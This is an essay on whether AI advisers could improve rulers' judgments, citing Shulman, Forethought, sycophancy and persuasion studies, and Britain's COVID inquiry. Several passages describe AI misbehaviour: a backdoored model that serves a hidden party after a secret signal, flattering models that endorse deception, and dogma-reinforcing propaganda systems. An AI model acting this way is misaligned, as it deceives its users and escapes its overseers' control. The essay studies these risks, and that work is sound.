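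With AI, a leader would no longer need to compromise between an adviser who shares her views and one her opponents trust. She could consult a like-minded system in private, then ask a system her opponents trust for a second opinion and publish it only if it supported her. This would be legitimating use, at very little expense. Shulman's proposal works against this if anyone can put the same question to the trusted system, because the leader then cannot hide an unwelcome answer.

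### Loyalty and competence

Rulers who fear a coup have a different reason to avoid the best adviser. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, modelled a dictator who chooses a chief minister, or vizier, while enemies plot against him. A competent vizier is better than a mediocre one at judging which plotters are worth joining, so weak dictators hire mediocre but loyal men. Threats do not solve the problem, because the dictator must survive the treason to punish the traitor.

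AI could remove this trade-off between ability and loyalty if rulers could verify that it was loyal. A system with no ambitions of its own could be highly capable without being dangerous to its owner. Machiavelli's warning that a very prudent minister will soon take the state from his ruler would not apply to such a system.

At present nobody can verify an AI system's loyalty that well. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that a developer could train a model to behave normally until it received a secret signal, and then to serve someone else. An army's AI systems, for example, could switch to working for the contractor that supplied them. He thought it would be very difficult to rule this out for a model from another company or country. The ruler must therefore trust the people who build and inspect the system, and faces the same trade-off between skill and loyalty in choosing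 them. An insecure ruler may well prefer an inferior system made by loyal engineers at home to a better one from abroad.

If engineers do solve this problem, the result is not obviously good. Egorov and Sonin's model implies that frightened dictators govern with second-rate staff, which presumably makes them worse at both running the economy and repressing people. A loyal and brilliant AI would make them better at both.

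### Flattery and dogma

Hythloday complained in *Utopia* that courtiers wait to hear what the great man thinks and then agree with him. AI systems have shown a similar tendency. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions during training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

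In the same study, people discussed their personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Most people hear some criticism from friends and colleagues, but a head of government may hear very little, so a flattering AI could do more harm when it advises a ruler than when it advises most people. The study did not test powerful people. Developers have worked on the problem since, but companies will be under pressure to supply flattery as long as users prefer it.

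*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. In randomised trials, 2,500 people evaluated information with versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better and showed less bias than people with a neutral one, and the benefit was larger when they encountered opposing views. Yet they underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. This supports Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite case, though the trials tested judgments about information, not moral judgments.

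Adding an adviser can make another less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader who can consult a loyal but poorly informed adviser, a well-informed but biased one, or both. A biased adviser will tell the truth if a lie would push the leader's decision too far even for him. Suppose the leader must choose a number between 0 and 1, and she and each adviser have equally good information. With one adviser, his report moves her choice by 0.25, and he stays honest if the number he wants differs from hers by up to 0.125. With two honest advisers, each report moves her choice by only 0.2, so the limit falls to 0.1. An adviser who wants a number 0.11 higher than hers would therefore tell the truth if he were the only adviser, but lie if she also had a second, honest one. So a leader may do better to leave out a loyal adviser to keep the expert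 honest.

The same logic suggests that very capable AI may make a leader's human advisers less candid about facts. If she can already learn most of what can be known from her AI, each adviser's report will barely affect her decision, and exaggerating will be safer. Shulman proposes cross-examining advisers, human or artificial, to deal with dishonesty. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker AI that the leader trusts might be able to test the claims of a stronger one that she doesn't.

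An honest AI could also point out value judgments that experts leave unstated, such as the diet assumed in Song Jian's estimate of China's "optimal" population. Ministers would then have to defend some apparent calculations as moral choices. Though modest, this help might well do more good than telling ministers what to value.

On candour, Shulman worries most that rulers will order AI to protect what they already believe. Someone who is certain that a religion or ideology is true may see an AI that disagrees as faulty and ask for one that strengthens their commitment, even though few people would buy a service that promised to lie to them, and even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, or "truth". Such an AI would reason normally about plumbing and computer code but strangely about sacred subjects. Iran's clerics, for example, might notice that some AI systems weaken faith and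 others strengthen it, and choose the second kind for everyone, including themselves.

Over time this could affect who rules. Shulman imagines a party that scores its officials for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. The officials who rose to the top would be those who had come to believe the party line most completely. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to lead the Soviet Union while privately thinking much of the system was terrible, and a party with such tools might never produce another leader like him. Shulman offers limited remedies, such as studying the process so that dictators can at least avoid deluding themselves by accident. He also suggests refusing to supply powerful models for propaganda, though he admits that freely available models would make refusal less effective.

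### Will rulers listen?

There is good evidence that AI can change moral judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, showed people advice from ChatGPT, then asked them whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and people moved towards whichever answer they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much the advice had affected them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

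These results are some evidence that people would listen to AI about which goals to pursue, but they give little reason to expect that the advice would improve those goals. Arguments for opposite conclusions persuaded people in the first experiment. Most of those people also had nothing at stake, whereas a ruler may have to give up a war or a province, and people with more power seem to take less advice.

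Forethought gives two reasons why a sound moral argument might not change what a ruler does. On one theory, believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. Rulers who understand this may prefer not to learn which acts are wrong, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. On the rival theory, a person can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and not care, so even a perfect argument may have no effect. A ruler may also be unable to understand the argument, since a conclusion they would reach after a million years of thought may be beyond them today. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

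Shulman's argument relies on incentives and does not require rulers to become better people. If voters could ask a trustworthy AI which party would leave them better off in four years, even 5 per cent of them voting on the answer could decide elections. Leaders could also use the AI's advice as cover for unpopular but sensible policies. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is often a contest, in which an opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that most people would be horrified by such a plan, and that it usually works only because voters blame the wrong side, a mistake better AI would help them avoid.

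This argument is strong when decisions affect voters, but much weaker when the victims cannot vote, as with the Indians under Charles V, foreigners in a war or people not yet born. An honest AI would help voters see what a policy was doing to these people, but the voters might not care. Rulers' incentive is weaker still without elections, although even a dictator has some reason to avoid disasters that could bring him down.

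### Getting it done

Charles V accepted much of his advisers' case but failed to make his colonists obey. AI could help a lot with this kind of failure. Shulman argues that leaders have too few people who are both trustworthy and expert enough to push a policy through a bureaucracy, and that AI would end this shortage. An AI adviser could find the regulation or committee holding up a vaccine and tell the president which official to replace.

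AI advice could also reach lower-level officials. Shulman suggests that a local official who reports bad news could avoid blame by saying that the AI had recommended reporting it. The American cities that stopped sending successful letters because nobody had time could have an AI send them every year.

A government that gets better at carrying out its decisions can also carry out bad ones more easily. Núñez Vela's army failed because his own side betrayed him, and many worse rulers have failed for the same reason. Shulman warns that AI soldiers and police could replace the people who might refuse to take part in a coup, and wants developers to build systems that would also refuse and let rival parties check that they would. Better advisers could make outcomes worse if rulers' power to enforce decisions grows faster than their judgment improves.

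### The pandemic test

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he thinks AI advisers could have prevented or made much less harmful. The pandemic cost the world more than $10 trillion, and governments knew that a pandemic was likely eventually. He estimates that spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. AI forecasts could have shown China's leaders early on how much an outbreak might damage the Communist Party. They could also have shown President Trump that larger vaccine purchases and trials that deliberately infected volunteers would make vaccines available months sooner and improve his chances of re-election.

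Britain's experience is a useful check because a public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, has examined how ministers used their advisers. In *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, Hallett (2025) summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. According to modelling she accepted, locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48 per cent of the total. Earlier and milder measures might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

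Much of this supports Shulman. In early March the government's scientists thought infections were doubling every five or six days, when they were doubling about every three, and that Britain was further behind Italy than it was. Hallett's first report, in July 2024, had found that the country had prepared for the wrong disease, influenza, and that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not questioned it enough. An AI that read hospital records from around the world could probably have corrected the estimated doubling time within days, and ministers who wanted to save lives would have had good reason to act sooner.

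The autumn of 2020 fits his account less well. By then the government understood the virus far better. On 21 September its scientific advisers put a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of a list of measures to consider introducing immediately. Prime Minister Boris Johnson chose milder restrictions, then ordered a second lockdown in England from 5 November. Hallett concluded that acting in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided that lockdown. She also described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government, which a more accurate forecast would not have fixed.

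Shulman could reply that Johnson did not have one forecast that everyone trusted. The day before his advisers recommended a circuit breaker, he listened to several scientists who opposed a lockdown. An AI with a long record of accurate predictions might have settled how many people would die under each policy. That would have helped a great deal and might have been enough. But some of the disagreement was about how to weigh the deaths of mostly old people against children's schooling, lost income and personal freedom, and ministers who accepted the same forecasts could still disagree about that.

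Britain had a body meant for such questions, the Moral and Ethical Advisory Group. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Moral and Ethical Advisory Group* (2019) is dated 27 November, about five weeks before China reported the first cluster of cases. The group advised the health department during the pandemic, but there is little public sign that Johnson or his cabinet asked it how to weigh lives against the harms of a lockdown, or that its views affected when England locked down. Ministers consulted their scientific advisers constantly and appeared beside them on television. They could easily have consulted the ethics group too, and since they apparently made so little use of it, it is hard to see why they would have consulted an AI on the same question.

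The pandemic was also a favourable case for Shulman's argument because nearly everyone wanted to end it with few deaths. His imaginary adviser persuades Trump by appealing to his re-election, and this works because getting vaccines out early would have served both Trump and the public. An adviser that serves a leader's interests very well is much less reassuring when those interests differ from the public's.

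### Where the comparison with human advisers fails

An AI adviser could be more capable than Las Casas or Oppenheimer, and it could also advise everyone at once. Truman's officials kept the Joint Chiefs' paper from the scientists, but a government that used a widely available AI could not stop its critics from asking the same system similar questions. Shulman hopes that people of different parties and countries will train AI systems to make accurate predictions, examine what the systems have learned, and find that the systems agree, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. If that happens, leaders will have advisers whom their opponents trust more than any in the past.

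Rulers can also alter an AI adviser. Henry VIII could execute Thomas More but could not make him approve of the annulment, and people could infer from More's resignation that a man with much to lose thought the king was wrong. If an AI system objects, its owner may be able to retrain it or replace it with a copy that does not object. Observers also learn less from the system's objection because it loses nothing by objecting. Unless outsiders can see how a ruler has changed an AI system, its approval will be weak evidence that a policy is right.

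Human advisers bring values learned from a society much larger than the court, which has sometimes made them useful critics. Charles could not easily find eminent theologians who agreed with Sepúlveda. A ruler with an obedient AI could produce thousands of pages of excellent theology for any position. Shulman notes that very few scientists will argue that the earth is a few thousand years old, and that cheap AI labour would end that kind of shortage.

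Other differences might make an AI better than human advisers at changing a ruler's ends. An AI could spend months discussing a moral question with a ruler, more patiently than any confessor, and might find an argument that nobody has thought of. The record of human advisers contains no such case, so it doesn't show that this would fail. A few people in the record did change their ends after long study of a subject. Las Casas gave up the Indians he held, and most members of the Lockhart Commission abandoned their initial strict views on obscenity. They had all chosen to spend time on the question or had a duty to, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most powerful people will spend that time.

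### Can moral thinking wait for AI?

If AI will soon be better at ethics than any philosopher, it may seem sensible to postpone hard moral questions until it can answer them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argues that we can expect quick progress because philosophy needs little slow laboratory work. He puts the odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent.

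It would be hard to know when that had happened. Shulman has suggested training several AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning, such as how much weight to give to intuitions or to simplicity. Researchers would then test the systems on questions with known answers, including very hard ones. One test might be whether a system given only what people knew in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. Researchers would put moral questions to the system that did best. The method assumes that good reasoning about physics carries over to ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is the most promising plan but accepts that it could fail, because a system might reason perfectly from mistaken moral intuitions.

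Rulers might not act on an AI's answer even if it is correct. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, agrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill that people told to do something unwelcome would probably either not believe the AI or not care. He concludes that, after thorough testing, people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics. Rulers could then no longer ignore good advice, but those who would not follow an adviser on one question have even less reason to let it decide all of them. He suggests that rivals might agree to the handoff because each expects the AI to take their side. That could happen, but they would be agreeing because they were sure of their own views, so the first unwelcome decision would test the agreement.

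Developers must also make some moral decisions before an AI adviser gives any advice. They must decide whether it will raise objections that nobody asked for, whether its owner can switch those objections off, and what to do when it reaches a conclusion that seems bizarre. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Bentham's Bulldog discussed the risk that developers will reject AI systems whose moral conclusions seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Accepting strange conclusions is risky too, because they may be wrong. People will need some moral judgment of their own to tell which ones are right before they can safely rely on the AI's judgment.

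Mistakes made early could be hard to undo. Another essay from Forethought argues that good tools for reasoning help people recognise and build better ones, while bad tools make it harder to notice that anything is wrong. AI systems may strengthen this tendency because developers train new models partly on what older ones wrote. The essay also argues that some correction is likely, since people lose trust in sources that mislead them, but that AI may change faster than people can adapt.

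Much moral philosophy could wait. A government does not need to settle the moral status of every possible digital mind this year, and it might do better to ask again when it has more help. Waiting is riskier when leaders are about to take a public position. Nixon had committed himself before the marijuana commission reported, so a better report would probably not have changed his mind. British ministers took no position on embryo research, so they could accept whatever Parliament decided. A leader who expects much better moral advice in a few years has good reason to avoid promises that would make the advice embarrassing to follow.
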